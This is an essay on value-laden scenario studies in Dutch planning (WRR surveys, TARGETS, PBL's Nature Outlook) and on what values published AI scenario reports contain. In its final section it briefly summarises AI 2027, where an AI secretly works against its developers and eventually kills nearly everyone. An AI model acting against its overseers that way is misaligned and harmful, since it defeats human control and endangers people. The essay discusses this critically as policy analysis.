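The assumptions shared by all four scenarios also favour Preserving. The Council warns that Preserving could have a radical effect on economic growth, but the scenarios assume that incomes grow as fast under Preserving as under Utilizing. They therefore leave out the loss of income that opponents of Preserving probably fear most.

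The Council cites three estimates of conventional natural gas, from 9,200 to 12,600 exajoules. The cautious reserve figure of 10,000 falls within that range, while the optimistic figure of 15,000 is above all three estimates. An optimist could defend the higher figure by counting gas that is harder to extract, but that argument needs geological evidence.

### Food, where the facts stayed the same

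In the chapter on food, the researchers treated facts as they had in the land-use study. Land, water and the yields of each farming system are the same for all four perspectives, which differ only in what people eat and how farmers work. "Globally oriented" farmers use fertiliser wherever it is most effective and harvest up to 10 tonnes of grain per hectare. "Locally oriented" farmers avoid fertiliser and pesticides where they can, and harvest about 4 tonnes. A Western diet requires 4.2 kilograms of grain per person per day, including the grain fed to animals, and a moderate one requires 2.4.

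Saving combines global farming with the moderate diet and could feed 44 billion people, while Managing combines local farming with the Western diet and could feed 11 billion. The Council tested every combination against low and high United Nations projections for 2040, of 7.7 and 11.3 billion people. Managing has 4.5 billion tonnes of grain to spare under the low projection but is 1.4 billion tonnes short under the high one, in which case the Council calls it unattainable.

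That verdict depends on the Council's requirement that every region have 10% more food than it needs. Without this safety margin, the world in the high projection could grow just enough, 17.5 billion tonnes for a need of about 17.2 billion. Readers can see what would make Managing feasible (fewer people, less meat or a smaller margin) and which of these are choices. They can't do this with the energy chapter, because its choices and beliefs change together.

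### Three worldviews in one model

Researchers at RIVM, the Dutch institute for public health and the environment, were working on the same problem with computer models of the whole world. *Global modelling* (1999) recounts that world models, which began with the Club of Rome in the early 1970s, gave useful qualitative results, but that scientists criticised them as incomplete and of doubtful validity, and the approach never entered the mainstream. Rotmans and van Asselt's *Uncertainty in integrated assessment modelling* describes the newer "integrated assessment" models as attempts to cover the social, economic, environmental and institutional sides of a problem together.

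Jan Rotmans, Bert de Vries, Marjolein van Asselt and others built TARGETS, a model that simulates world population, energy, water, food, the environment and the climate. Rotmans and van Asselt later continued this line of work at Maastricht. Many of the model's equations contain numbers that nobody knows. Modellers usually pick a best estimate or try a range, one number at a time. The TARGETS team thought that a person's guesses about different numbers tend to follow a pattern, and they took the patterns from cultural theory.

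Cultural theory comes from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and was developed with, among others, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and Michael Thompson, the co-author of the ball metaphor. Its claim is that people's ideas about nature and risk support the way of life they prefer. Hierarchists like ranks and rules, egalitarians like close groups of equals, and individualists like to make their own bargains. Van Asselt and Rotmans (1996), in *Uncertainty in perspective*, characterise the three as follows:

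| | Hierarchist | Egalitarian | Individualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature is | tolerant within limits | fragile | robust |
| People are | sinful | good and malleable | self-seeking |
| Most important value | stability | equity and equality | growth |
| Attitude to risk | accepts it | avoids it | seeks it |
| Management style | control | prevention | adaptation |

The modellers turned each column into a "model route", a consistent set of choices for every disputed number or relationship in the model. For example, when the WRR wrote its report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming, while some other experts thought it might cause less than 1°C. An individualist route could use the low figure, a hierarchist route the middle of the panel's range and an egalitarian route the top. Each route would also have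 its own policy, such as waiting and adapting, or cutting emissions early.

Van Asselt, Rotmans and colleagues presented the approach in *Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Modelling* (1995), but they could describe the climate routes only in words because the model was late. In a 1996 paper, van Asselt and Rotmans applied the approach to whether the world was heading for overpopulation, where the points in dispute included uncertainties about fertility.

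### Who is in charge, and who is right

The TARGETS team then separated each perspective into a worldview (how someone believes the world works) and a management style (how they would govern it). Combining each of the three worldviews with each of the three management styles gives nine futures. The team called the three in which the people in charge are right about the world "utopias", and the six in which they are wrong "dystopias". Meadows, who co-wrote the Club of Rome's 1972 study, similarly told newspaper readers that in each future, people with one bias make policy and are either right or wrong.

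The harbour town can show what the extra six futures add (the figures are again invented). This time its inhabitants disagree about the sea. The individualists expect it to rise by 20 centimetres, the hierarchists by 50 and the egalitarians by 100, and each group would build a flood wall to match. A wall costs €0.4 million per centimetre, and every centimetre by which the sea exceeds it causes €2 million of damage. The total costs, in millions of euros, are:

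| Who builds the wall | Sea rises 20 cm | Sea rises 50 cm | Sea rises 100 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualists | **8** | 68 | 168 |
| Hierarchists | 20 | **20** | 120 |
| Egalitarians | 40 | 40 | **40** |

The utopias are in bold. If the researchers published only those, the egalitarians' wall would look five times as expensive as the individualists'. The full table shows that the egalitarians waste at most €32 million if they are wrong, while the individualists can pay €128 million more than necessary. Each column shows the effect of changing the policy while the sea stays the same, and each row does the reverse.

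The names are a little misleading. A "dystopia" in this scheme may involve nothing worse than a government spending too much on a flood wall, while a "utopia" may be a world with severe problems that the government foresaw. This simple form also assumes that the people in charge never change their minds, even if the water keeps rising.

### Should beliefs and values stay together?

The main argument for combining values and factual beliefs in one scenario is that many people combine them. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues found that the members of the public who knew most about science were the most divided along cultural lines over climate change, not the most worried about it. If the disagreement came only from a lack of information, the best informed should have agreed more. A scenario that combines a wish for growth with confidence in nature therefore describes real voters,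 who can recognise themselves in it.

There is also the practical reason that officials have to decide before the evidence is complete. *Duurzaamheid als uitdaging* ("Sustainability as a challenge"), a follow-up study for the WRR by Vermeulen, van der Waals and colleagues (1997), points out that every policy choice weighs ecological against social risks, whether or not anyone admits it. People fill part of the gap in knowledge with assumptions and estimates, and their perspectives influence how they deal with what is missing. Scenarios with the beliefs built in at least make those assumptions explicit.

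Critics argue that people who hold beliefs and values together may still be wrong to do so. If the energy scenarios differ in both geology and lifestyle, a reader can't tell whether a geological survey or an election should settle the disagreement. Combining facts with values can also protect mistakes. Once "there is plenty of gas" is part of a respectable perspective, an official who points out that the estimates are lower seems to be attacking someone's values.

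The Council was aware of this danger. It says that nobody has to keep the same perception of risk forever, because people can learn from new information. That is a good answer for a debate, but it doesn't help the reader of a finished scenario, where the number the researchers chose is fixed.

Some disagreements about facts end. Boersema (2001), in *How to Prepare for the Unknown*, observes that nobody is surprised when astronomers predict eclipses decades ahead, because the cause is understood. He is much more doubtful about predicting what unborn generations will need or want, and thinks that people who speak for them are describing their own wishes. Most of the numbers in an energy model are harder to predict than eclipses but easier to predict than the wants of future generations.

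A modeller could use that range to decide which factual assumptions to bundle with each perspective. Van Asselt and Rotmans (2002) distinguish several sources of uncertainty, including things that could be measured if someone paid for it, things on which the evidence conflicts, and things that can't be known. It would make sense to give every perspective the same range for gas reserves, which drilling can test, and to let perspectives differ on whether people will accept a simpler life in 2040. The Council did something close to this for food, and its food results are easier to interpret than its energy results.

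Crossing worldviews with management styles goes further, but it multiplies the work. Three perspectives become nine futures, and the WRR's four would become sixteen, which is a lot for policymakers who found even four complicated.

The nine futures don't fully separate facts from values either. The cultural types pair each management style with a value, so egalitarians prefer prevention and also put equality first. But a shipowner who cares only about growth might want the highest wall because floods are bad for business. To represent her, the researchers would have to vary values as a third factor, which would make 27 futures. They would also need values to compare the results, since the harbour table lists only euros and doesn't show whose houses flood.

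The bundled scenarios are probably enough to start a public debate, because people can recognize their own views in them. A council about to spend money on a wall also needs at least some of the mismatched scenarios, because they show what happens if the council is wrong about the facts.

### Are there really three kinds of people?

Critics of cultural theory object that many people don't fit one type on every subject. The members of the Council didn't either. In their own advice, they chose a position between Managing and Preserving for energy, between Utilizing and Saving for food, and between Preserving and Saving for nature. The Council replies that its perspectives are ideal types, extreme cases that make the differences visible. This is a reasonable defence of the scenarios, which only need to mark out the range of opinion, but it does little to support the stronger claim that the types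 explain what people believe.

Surveys have cast doubt on that stronger claim. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that people's scores on the cultural types accounted for only a small part of the differences in how they rated risks. Defenders of the theory answer that it describes social settings more than fixed personalities, and that the same person may think like an individualist at work and like an egalitarian in a neighbourhood group. If so, a questionnaire filled in once may miss the pattern. But this also makes the theory harder to test and weakens the case for building one type into a model that covers a hundred years.

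The types also combine beliefs that have no logical connection. Someone may think that nature is fragile and people are selfish, and conclude that only strict control will work. She shares the egalitarians' view of nature, the individualists' view of people and the hierarchists' management style. The WRR had already noted that beliefs about nature and beliefs about society can vary independently, and its four perspectives leave more room for this than the three cultural types. However, researchers can less easily rig a set of types taken from an existing theory than one they invent themselves.

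Cultural theory also has a fourth type, the fatalist, who believes that nature is capricious and planning is pointless. TARGETS leaves fatalists out. That seems reasonable for the management styles, since a fatalist has no policy to simulate, but less so for the worldviews, because nature could be capricious whoever is in charge. In the harbour town, including the fatalist's worldview would add a fourth column to the table, for a sea that rises by an amount none of the three groups had planned for.

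## Who chooses the positions, and are the results used?

The TARGETS modellers took their positions from anthropology, but the WRR had to find its own, and it changed its mind several times between its first long-term survey in 1977 and the four rural positions of 1992.

### Two growth rates and no politics

A committee of Council members and outside experts prepared the first survey, the WRR's *The next twenty-five years* (1977). The committee extended existing trends in sixteen sectors under two assumptions about economic growth. In variant A, the economy keeps growing by 3% a year until 2000. In variant B, growth gradually falls to zero as people become more concerned about the environment. The variants reflected a disagreement about which future was more plausible, and nobody had to say which one they preferred.

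The Council looked back on this survey in *Government and Future Research* (1989), the English summary of a 1988 report. Readers had mostly used the variants as forecasts, which the Council had not intended, possibly because nationally known experts had written them. On unemployment, at least, the expectations of 1977 turned out to be wrong. The target was then 150,000 unemployed, which the Council doubted the country could reach, and about ten years later 665,000 people were out of work. The Council thought that even an accurate forecast might not have helped, because people in 1977 would probably have found it unacceptable. Only a decade earlier, they had considered 80,000 high.

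### Six visions of society

The Council made the values explicit in its second survey. It now saw the future as the unpredictable result of people pursuing different aims, and thought researchers could at least work out the consequences of pursuing each one.

The WRR's *A policy-oriented survey of the future* (1980) contains six "characteristic visions" of society. The WRR started from the liberal, socialist and denominational (mostly Christian-democratic) traditions in Dutch politics and divided each into a technocratic and a sociocratic version. Roughly, people with a technocratic outlook rely on experts and large organisations, while those with a sociocratic outlook want citizens to arrange more among themselves. The WRR claimed that the six visions covered the whole range of conflicting Dutch political views about the future.

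The Council also worked out one scenario in detail as a provocation. The scenario came from Interfutures, a project of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In it, governments again give priority to economic growth and leave more to the market. The Council hoped that political parties and other groups would respond with their own futures. As it had expected, the reactions were mostly negative, and many people called for alternatives.

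Variant A of 1977 had closely resembled this scenario but caused little debate. WRR suggests that people argue more readily about goals than about "facts", and that the same future became controversial once the Council presented it as something people were pursuing. This is plausible, but other things had changed too. In 1977 anyone who disliked growth could turn to variant B, while the 1980 scenario stood alone in a report subtitled "An attempt to challenge". The Council had meant the scenario as a provocation, but within a few years the resistance had almost disappeared because most people had come to accept that future.

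The Council (WRR) then wrote the alternatives itself. *A Policy-oriented Survey of the Future* (1983) follows six ideal-type views through seven policy areas, from the distribution of income to foreign policy. The Council made no recommendations and said that none of these futures would come about as described. It wanted people to be able to compare the consequences of each view, including those the view's supporters didn't intend.

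Few politicians were interested. WRR blames the political climate, in which the government saw cuts and a return to the market as unavoidable and had little use for alternatives, which could even endanger the consensus its policy depended on. The Council is explaining the failure of its own study, so this account may be a little generous. But it also admits that the survey may have been too broad, since officials work in separate departments and tend to trust researchers more when the subject is narrow.

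### The complaint about caricatures

Some of the supposed adherents of the political visions also objected that the visions were caricatures. The Council kept this complaint in mind when it chose the positions for its land-use study in 1992.

The complaint is understandable. The Council described six visions in seven policy areas, and all seven descriptions of a vision had to follow from the same outlook. A real liberal may favour free trade and also want subsidies for the opera. An ideal type leaves out such exceptions, and as a result few liberals recognise the consistent liberal it describes.

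This was awkward for the Council, which had claimed in 1980 that the six visions represented the views people actually held. If a vision's supposed adherents reject the description of it, the study describes the consequences of a position that may have no supporters.

The Council's *Scope for Growth* (1987) put the rival visions aside and examined how fast the Dutch economy could grow. The Central Planning Office, the government's economic forecasters, had three scenarios, with growth rates from 1.25% to 4% a year. According to WRR, the report explored a scenario of balanced growth comparable with the highest of these, and found that unemployment could fall substantially at that rate. It also warned that the environment might not recover even if the government tackled the main sources of pollution, since some damage has many small causes and some comes from abroad.

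This kind of advice is hard to judge for anyone who doesn't put growth first. Suppose a reader would accept 2% growth in return for cleaner rivers. She can learn from the warnings what could go wrong in the growth scenario, but without a scenario built on her priorities, she can't see what she would have to give up for them. She also can't tell whether the Council thought her preference was unrealistic or just had a different one.

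By 1992 the Council was stating values openly again, but only about the countryside. This made the positions easier to recognise. A conservationist can agree with the nature position on farmland without also accepting a position on foreign policy, and an official at the agriculture ministry gets a study about agriculture. But such a study doesn't show how a choice in one field affects the others, which had been the main purpose of the general surveys.

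### Four views of nature

PBL had a similarly narrow subject for its Nature Outlook 2010–2040, but it arrived at its positions in a different way. Dammers and colleagues, who worked on the study, explain that the team first reviewed the literature on the state of Dutch nature and listed the main policy problems. A separate historical study looked at why people had become involved in nature conservation at all. Experts checked the results in workshops and interviews. The team then compared the problems with the motives and derived four challenges, each of which became a scenario:

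| Problem | Motive | Scenario | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of biodiversity | Nature has value in itself | Vital Nature | Restore internationally important species and habitats |
| Too little green space for people | Nature is beautiful | Recreational Nature | Make nature attractive and easy to reach |
| Unsustainable use of resources | People should use nature sustainably | Functional Nature | Use nature to store carbon or produce biomass, for example |
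| Nature policy obstructs building | Nature should be useful | Flexible Nature | Cut the costs of nature and its hindrance to other land uses |

Four problems and four motives could form sixteen pairs, but the team used only four. These are the most natural pairs, but people hold others. For example, someone may worry about species loss mainly because she finds a meadow without butterflies ugly. She would have to choose between Vital Nature and Recreational Nature.

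The team also preferred long-standing problems and motives that organisations had held for years. This guards against passing fashions, but it also means that a new value can't be included until some organisation has held it for years, which is awkward in a study that looks thirty years ahead.

The workshop participants worked for ministries, provinces, municipalities, nature organisations, research institutes and companies. The team chose them for their knowledge of nature, their ability to think about the long term and beyond their own profession, and the variety of their views. There were two workshops on nature on land and two on nature at sea. In the first workshop of each pair, participants produced "guiding ideas" such as "nature near home" or "natural recycling", grouped them, and developed them in keywords and sketches. The team turned these groups of ideas into storylines, making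 each as consistent and as different from the others as possible. In the second workshop, participants commented on the results and asked for changes such as more attention to cultural history.

Experts from the water boards and from farming were underrepresented, so the team interviewed some separately. The interviewees raised points that the workshops had missed. One was that farmers might do more for nature if officials treated them as entrepreneurs rather than recipients of subsidies. Farmers were a main party to the dispute that had led to the study, but through interviews their sector could add to the scenarios more easily than change the four challenges. Dammers and colleagues mention no workshop for citizens without a professional interest in nature.

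It is unclear who chose the positions. *Planning nature in urbanized countries*, a later calculation of the scenarios' costs and benefits, attributes the challenges to stakeholder workshops. The scenarios' makers say they derived the challenges themselves from material that experts had checked, then presented them to the workshop participants and saw no reason in the response to change them. The two accounts may both be true, but participants would have had less influence if they could only object to the challenges than if they had helped write them.

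The later paper also shows how easily a caricature can arise. It describes the fourth challenge as allowing real estate in and near protected areas. The same scenario is also described as offering fewer obstacles and lower costs, and a builder who would happily support that might not recognise his view in the later paper's description.

The team took one precaution that the WRR's political visions lacked. It assessed each scenario against the challenges of the other three, so a supporter of Vital Nature can see how that scenario would affect walkers and builders. It then separated what people want from what may happen to them by writing "context scenarios" about the economy, society and land use, and asking how achievable each kind of nature would be under them.

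### Where positions can come from

The Dutch studies drew their positions from several places, and each leaves out different people:

| Where the positions come from | Example | Who tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Party ideology | The six visions of 1980 | People whose concern has no established party, or who mix traditions |
| A policy debate | The four rural positions of 1992 | People who aren't taking part in the debate |
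| A social theory | The cultural types in TARGETS | People who don't fit one type |
| Workshops | The Nature Outlook | People whom nobody invited |

The environment illustrates the problem with party ideology. In 1977 it was important enough to distinguish variant A from variant B. In 1983 the Council compared the visions on seven subjects, including the environment, but none of the three traditions behind the visions was green. Environmentalists could read what liberals and socialists would do about pollution, but there was no vision of the future based on their own priorities.

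A survey would be another way to find positions, and it could reach people who never attend workshops. Suppose the harbour town's council asks 1,000 residents to rank jobs, nature and housing, and 380 put jobs first, 340 housing and 280 nature. Three scenarios, one for each first choice, seem to cover everybody.

But of the 340 people who put housing first, 240 put nature second and 100 put jobs second. In total, 520 residents rank nature above jobs and 480 rank jobs above nature. So although more residents put jobs first than any other goal, a majority would rather have clean water than keep the shipyard. The three scenarios don't show this, because the only housing scenario must either keep the shipyard or not, and so can't reflect the split among those 340 people.

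The number of possible positions also grows quickly with the number of goals. Three goals can be ranked in 6 ways, four in 24, and the eight in the land-use study in 40,320, without counting differences in how much of one goal a person would give up for another. Most of these rankings probably have no supporters, and a survey can help find the ones that do. But researchers can't learn much from a survey about preferences people haven't formed yet, and they still choose which goals it includes.

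Researchers cannot calculate how many positions to include. In their guide to building scenarios, Dammers and colleagues report that some developers at PBL prefer a single scenario because it is simple and quick, and that a client may also consider one enough. Other developers believe that the long term is always too uncertain for a single scenario, and that they have a duty to convince the client of this. The client, who pays for the study, can also set its main theme, methods and publication date. The number of positions therefore depends partly on the readers' patience and budget, which have little to do with how many views exist.

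A separate difficulty is that future generations can't attend a workshop or fill in a questionnaire. WRR considered whether policy could anticipate a later society's values and concluded that it couldn't, because policy always expresses a selection from the values people hold now. Groups with different views compete over that selection, and researchers can give them arguments by showing what each view would lead to. On this account, the positions in a scenario study represent the present population, even when the scenarios are set decades ahead.

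### What policymakers do with a set of scenarios

*Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (Dammers, van 't Klooster and de Wit, 2019) cites a 2008 survey of staff at Dutch ministries and related research institutes. Nearly all of them were familiar with scenarios, and more than 90% used them. By comparison, just over 60% knew the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds, and almost 30% used it.

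It is less clear that they use scenarios as their makers intended. Most of the evidence concerns descriptive scenarios, especially *Welfare, Prosperity and Quality of the Living Environment*, a set that the planning agencies published in 2006. The housing and planning ministry used the full set in only a few policy processes, including its agenda for regions with a shrinking population. For important decisions about where to build, it relied on a single scenario or forecast.

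The planners of Randstad 2040, a long-term strategy for the urban west of the Netherlands, considered only the two scenarios from 2006 with high economic growth. When the economic crisis came in 2008, nobody knew which of the planned investments would still be worthwhile if growth stayed low. The project leader explained that the planners had seen high growth as something to pursue, and feared that looking at low growth would discourage investors. The 2006 scenarios came without an explicit normative position, so the planners supplied their own by treating two descriptions of what might happen as a goal.

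Most cost-benefit analyses of motorway extensions similarly present only one scenario, even where the analysts calculated several. It is usually the one with the highest traffic growth, which makes a new lane look more valuable. Dammers and colleagues report that analysts sometimes come under pressure to make choices that favour a particular result. Not every such choice is tactical, though, because the law obliges ministries to assume the highest traffic growth for air quality near roads.

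Policymakers also have more ordinary reasons. Many find it hard to base a decision on several futures at once, and few studies include guidance on how to do it. Others say that negotiations between many organisations need one simple picture of the future.

These findings don't transfer directly to scenarios with stated values. An official who selects one of four descriptive scenarios is ignoring risks, since any of the other three may still happen. Selecting one of four normative scenarios can be sensible, because the makers wanted people to choose. But if he never looks at the other three, he doesn't learn what people who wanted something else lose by his choice. An official who avoids unwelcome growth figures will probably avoid unwelcome values as well, but this is a guess.

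The main evidence on whether the Nature Outlook was used comes from the team that made it. Dammers and colleagues state that policymakers who took part became more receptive to the results. This is some evidence of influence, but the team had an interest in finding it, and officials can be receptive without changing a budget. The team also drew recommendations from comparing the four scenarios, such as opening large nature areas to quiet forms of recreation, which combines two of them. They concluded that public organisations would keep an important role in creating nature even where companies were heavily involved.

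Textbooks on foresight advise scenario builders to leave future policy out of their scenarios, so that officials can test a new plan against each one. This is difficult in practice, because governments influence so much of what the scenarios describe. Many Dutch policy documents copied figures from the 2006 scenarios without noticing that these assumed existing national policy would continue. A normative scenario deliberately includes future policy, since it describes what a government would do if it held certain values. Officials therefore can't use it to test that same policy, which is a good reason to have context scenarios alongside it.

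Studies of other fields suggest that the difficulty extends beyond planners. In *A history of futures*, Haasnoot and Middelkoop (2012) reviewed six decades of scenarios in Dutch water policy. They found that the scenarios had helped people learn about possible impacts and which measures would work, and that exploring several futures had improved the chances of robust decisions. But policymakers were not yet making full use of the method when deciding under uncertainty. *Anticipatory governance for newcomers*, a comparison of four countries, describes Dutch policymaking as relying more on evidence-based forecasts for separate issues than on broad scans for unexpected developments.

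### A blind spot in the country that had tried it

The Council returned to the subject in *Uit zicht* ("Out of sight"; Van Asselt, Faas and colleagues, 2010). Its researchers interviewed civil servants in strategy posts, examined the 24 futures studies that these officials mentioned, and looked at three policy files, on ageing, health care and climate change. They found that every ministry paid attention to futures studies and that most regularly made or used them. A European inventory listed 273 Dutch studies, 80% of them for bodies connected to the government. But there was little empirical research on how these studies affected policy.

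*Exploring Futures for Policymaking* (2010), the WRR's English summary, calls normative exploration a blind spot in the Netherlands. It defines normative exploration as offering several policy choices with an explicit estimate of how desirable each is, and for whom. The WRR had published six normative visions of Dutch society thirty years earlier.

The finding covers only the studies that strategists had in mind when researchers asked them, so it leaves out any normative study that nobody in a ministry remembers. It is still evidence about use, and it fits what the WRR found in the 1980s when it compared official futures studies across twelve fields. The WRR reports that only a few of them contained alternative scenarios based on different values. Nearly all used the middle one of three official population projections, rarely with a reason, although the researchers had quite different interests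 in the matter. Many included the expectation that the government would "withdraw", sometimes as a prediction and sometimes as a wish. The full report, *Government and Future Research* (1988), recommended paying more attention to alternatives and less to the continuation of trends.

PBL published the Nature Outlook two years after the Council's warning, and *European Nature in the Plural*, another study with normative scenarios, in 2017. The Board of Government Advisors, which advises the Dutch state on spatial quality, later included PBL's 2023 spatial scenarios in *Future thinking*, a handbook that grew out of lectures and workshops in 2022 and 2023. The handbook includes PBL's approach as one of twelve methods and lists "value-driven scenario studies" in its glossary.

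The handbook turns the four scenarios into an exercise. Participants choose an area and divide into four groups, each of which receives one scenario. In "Globally Enterprising", large companies lead; in "Fast World", digital technology makes distance unimportant; in "Green Country", nature has a great deal of room; and in "Regionally Rooted", communities take the initiative. Each group draws on a map how the area could develop by 2050. The groups then compare their maps, look for overlap and discuss which choices would suit which place. Officials can also use the scenarios for "crash tests" of their existing plans. A second method in the handbook uses the same scenarios to make timelines up to 2100.

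The exercise has an advantage over reading a report, because participants have to reason from a position that may not be their own. But they don't choose the positions, and none of the seven steps involves adding a fifth. Another method in the handbook, "Reframing", comes closer to giving participants that choice. Before designing anything, they identify the stories and values they expect to see in a future society and decide which ones they want to strengthen.

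The WRR contributed a method for representing future generations, who cannot attend workshops. In "Intergenerational design", which it tried out with eight participants in 2021, half the group stays in the present and the other half imagines living in 2060. Each half writes eight policy proposals on a problem such as the housing shortage. Both then choose six from the combined list, divide sixty points among them, and negotiate until they agree. The participants who imagine living in 2060 still defend the preferences of people alive today. The Board of Government Advisors nevertheless values the exercise as a way to give the interests of later generations more consideration in present decisions.

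## Which values do existing scenarios of AI contain?

Most published scenarios of artificial intelligence (AI) differ in how fast the technology improves and who controls it. Few begin with what people want. The rest still contain values, because their writers choose which futures to describe and which words to use for them.

### What varies from one scenario to the next

Official scenarios tend to vary the pace of progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), presents four scenarios as a baseline for studying AI's effects. They range from stalled to accelerated progress, according to a summary alongside the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The scenarios draw on expert opinion and the OECD's indicators of what AI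 systems can do.

The British government has a similar set of five scenarios, which cover the next four years. They range from AI progress slowing and causing less disruption than expected to AI progress accelerating rapidly, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). In *AI Scenarios 2030*, the Government Office for Science explains that it worked with experts from government, universities and industry. It wants departments to use the scenarios as a shared baseline and to stress-test policies against them, checking whether each policy would still work if events took a different turn.

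Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, used a more elaborate method in *Advanced AI*. They began with 25 developments that could matter to policymakers, kept nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. For example, they asked whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, and whether 20 or more countries, including the United States and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest.

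The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five scenarios with two endings each, the longest of which runs to 2032. It shows readers only two of the variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Twenty experts commented on drafts. The team invited people from universities, civil society and government, and excluded anyone with direct ties to industry.

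A Dutch study focuses on who has access to AI. In *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI*, Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues (2025) present three scenarios written for the Dutch intelligence service and the authority that supervises digital infrastructure. The scenarios look three to five years ahead and leave out AI that matches humans at most tasks. They vary along two axes: whether the Netherlands and the rest of the European Union (EU) can use the newest AI, and how far AI spreads into daily life. The Clingendael Institute, where the team works, invited people from think tanks, the government and the AI sector to a workshop on the four combinations of these axes. The team then added the availability of open models as a third dimension and dropped the combination that most resembled the present.

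*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells a single story until it splits into two endings. They tested their ideas in tabletop exercises and collected comments from over a hundred people. In the story, an American company automates its own research. Late in 2027 its staff find evidence that their best AI is working against them, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending the company keeps using it, and a few years later AI kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending the company builds a safer system and people stay in charge.

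These teams did not work independently. The Centre for Future Generations consulted Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland, among other experts, Hobbs and Docherty contributed as individuals, and the Centre's staff used the computing projections in *AI 2027* as an upper limit for their own. If the teams agree that pace and control matter most, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent teams.

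### The futures that were left out, and the names of the others

Some companies publish the weights of their models, the numbers that make a trained model work, so that anyone can run or alter the models. The Centre for Future Generations considered a future in which very powerful models are public and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The team dropped it because futures with misuse seemed more relevant to policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable, "not because it is unlikely". That future fixes the answers to two of the nine two-option questions, so dropping it ruled out 128 of the 512 possible combinations, though some of those would have been dropped for other reasons.

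That choice is sensible for an official who worries about cyberattacks, but less helpful to someone who wants the strongest models to be public. One ending includes harmless open models, but they are older or smaller, so this reader never sees what her preferred future would look like if it went well.

In that ending, called "A bright winter", a huge training run disappoints, AI shares plunge and several start-ups lose their funding. People get time to adapt, and by 2029 AI is cheap and available to nearly everyone. The name implies that this is a good outcome, but an investor, or a patient waiting for a drug that better AI might have found, could call the same events a failure.

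Earlier in the same scenario, by the Centre for Future Generations, dinner guests debate whether automating everything improves life or just speeds up consumerism. A normative study would probably start from this disagreement, but the scenario covers it in one sentence and then turns to energy grids.

One of the nine questions also contains a judgment about what success means. The question is whether a method exists that reliably makes AI systems share "their developer's goals". If one does, people no longer need to fear an AI that pursues goals of its own, but whether they like the result depends on who the developer is. The team evidently saw this, because in the ending "Silicon blackmail" a few companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them.

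The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)*, an earlier set of five scenarios, unintentionally reveals the government's values. It opens with three AI-generated pictures of a positive future: a busy trade centre, a classroom where children learn about AI, and a living room with cleaning robots. Most people would be happy with at least one of these, but all three contain more technology than today, and none would appeal to someone who wants fewer screens and more time outdoors.

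### A stated standard, and how much it settles

Gomes and colleagues are much more explicit. They judge each scenario by the six interests in the Dutch government's 2023 security strategy: territorial security, physical safety, the economy, the environment, stability at home and the international legal order. They rate AI's impact on each interest as low, medium or high:

| Scenario | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
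|---|---|---|---|
| Open AI for everyone | Legal order | The other five | – |
| AI everywhere, fierce competition | – | Territory, physical safety, economy | Environment, stability at home, legal order |
| Dependence on the US or China | – | – | All six |

Anyone can look up where this standard comes from and object to it, but the ratings also contain judgments that the strategy doesn't settle. In the first scenario, a swarm of drones sets five container ships alight in the port of Rotterdam, and terrorists can easily get such weapons. Yet territorial security and physical safety rate only "medium". They rate "high" in the third scenario, where nobody attacks the Netherlands, but the power fails for days and foreign companies control the software that keeps people safe.

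The report treats dependence as worse than terrorism but doesn't explain how the authors weighed the two. They may be right, though many people who live near the port would probably disagree. The report also doesn't rate the present, because the authors had dropped the scenario closest to it, so readers can't tell whether "medium" means worse than now.

The ratings also leave out benefits. In the second scenario, AI halves the average wait for a first diagnosis in Dutch emergency departments. This is good for patients, but a scale from low to high impact cannot record an improvement.

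The third scenario treats a change of values as a harm because of how the change happens, whatever the new values are. The Dutch lose "narrative sovereignty" as they absorb ideas about security, identity and norms from American or Chinese systems instead of forming them in their own democratic debate. This objection follows from a standard that includes the democratic rule of law, but it leaves open what to think if people later approve of the norms they absorbed.

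In the same scenario, a character who loves gadgets, Sytse, discovers on the third day of a power cut that he feels more human without AI. He wonders whether the data centres could stay off a little longer. His wish conflicts with economic security and belongs to a normative position that none of the six interests covers. The scenario does not explore what a country that shared this position would gain or lose.

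Near the end of the report, Gomes and colleagues ask whether the Netherlands should treat AI as a private good or a public one. They call this a core strategic question and want a minister for digital affairs to draw up a long-term vision based on values. Either answer could have been the starting point for a scenario, but they ask the question only after the scenarios are finished, so readers cannot see what each answer would lead to.

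### Is survival enough of a value?

*AI 2027* says that it aims for predictive accuracy and that neither of its endings is a recommendation. It is therefore partly a forecast, unlike the other sets of scenarios. It may also seem to need no normative position, since nearly everyone prefers living to dying.

Readers can compare the two endings without an explicit normative position, but the slowdown ending is harder to judge on its own. Humanity survives and grows rich, but a few officials and company leaders hold more power than any government in history. This is a flawed success for a reader who puts survival first, while one who cares most about self-government may call it a defeat despite the survival. With only these two endings, the second reader has to choose between extinction and rule by a committee, and can't see what she would have to give up on a third path.

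### A study that asks what people want

*AI no longer has a plug* (2020), a study by the Dutch foresight foundation STT, is the third part of a series on the future of AI. In her foreword, Maria de Kleijn-Lloyd, who chaired the foundation's think tank on AI, lists three problems: what AI is, which scenarios exist, and who determines "what we want", and on what basis. The study focuses on the last of these and is meant to start a broad public discussion.

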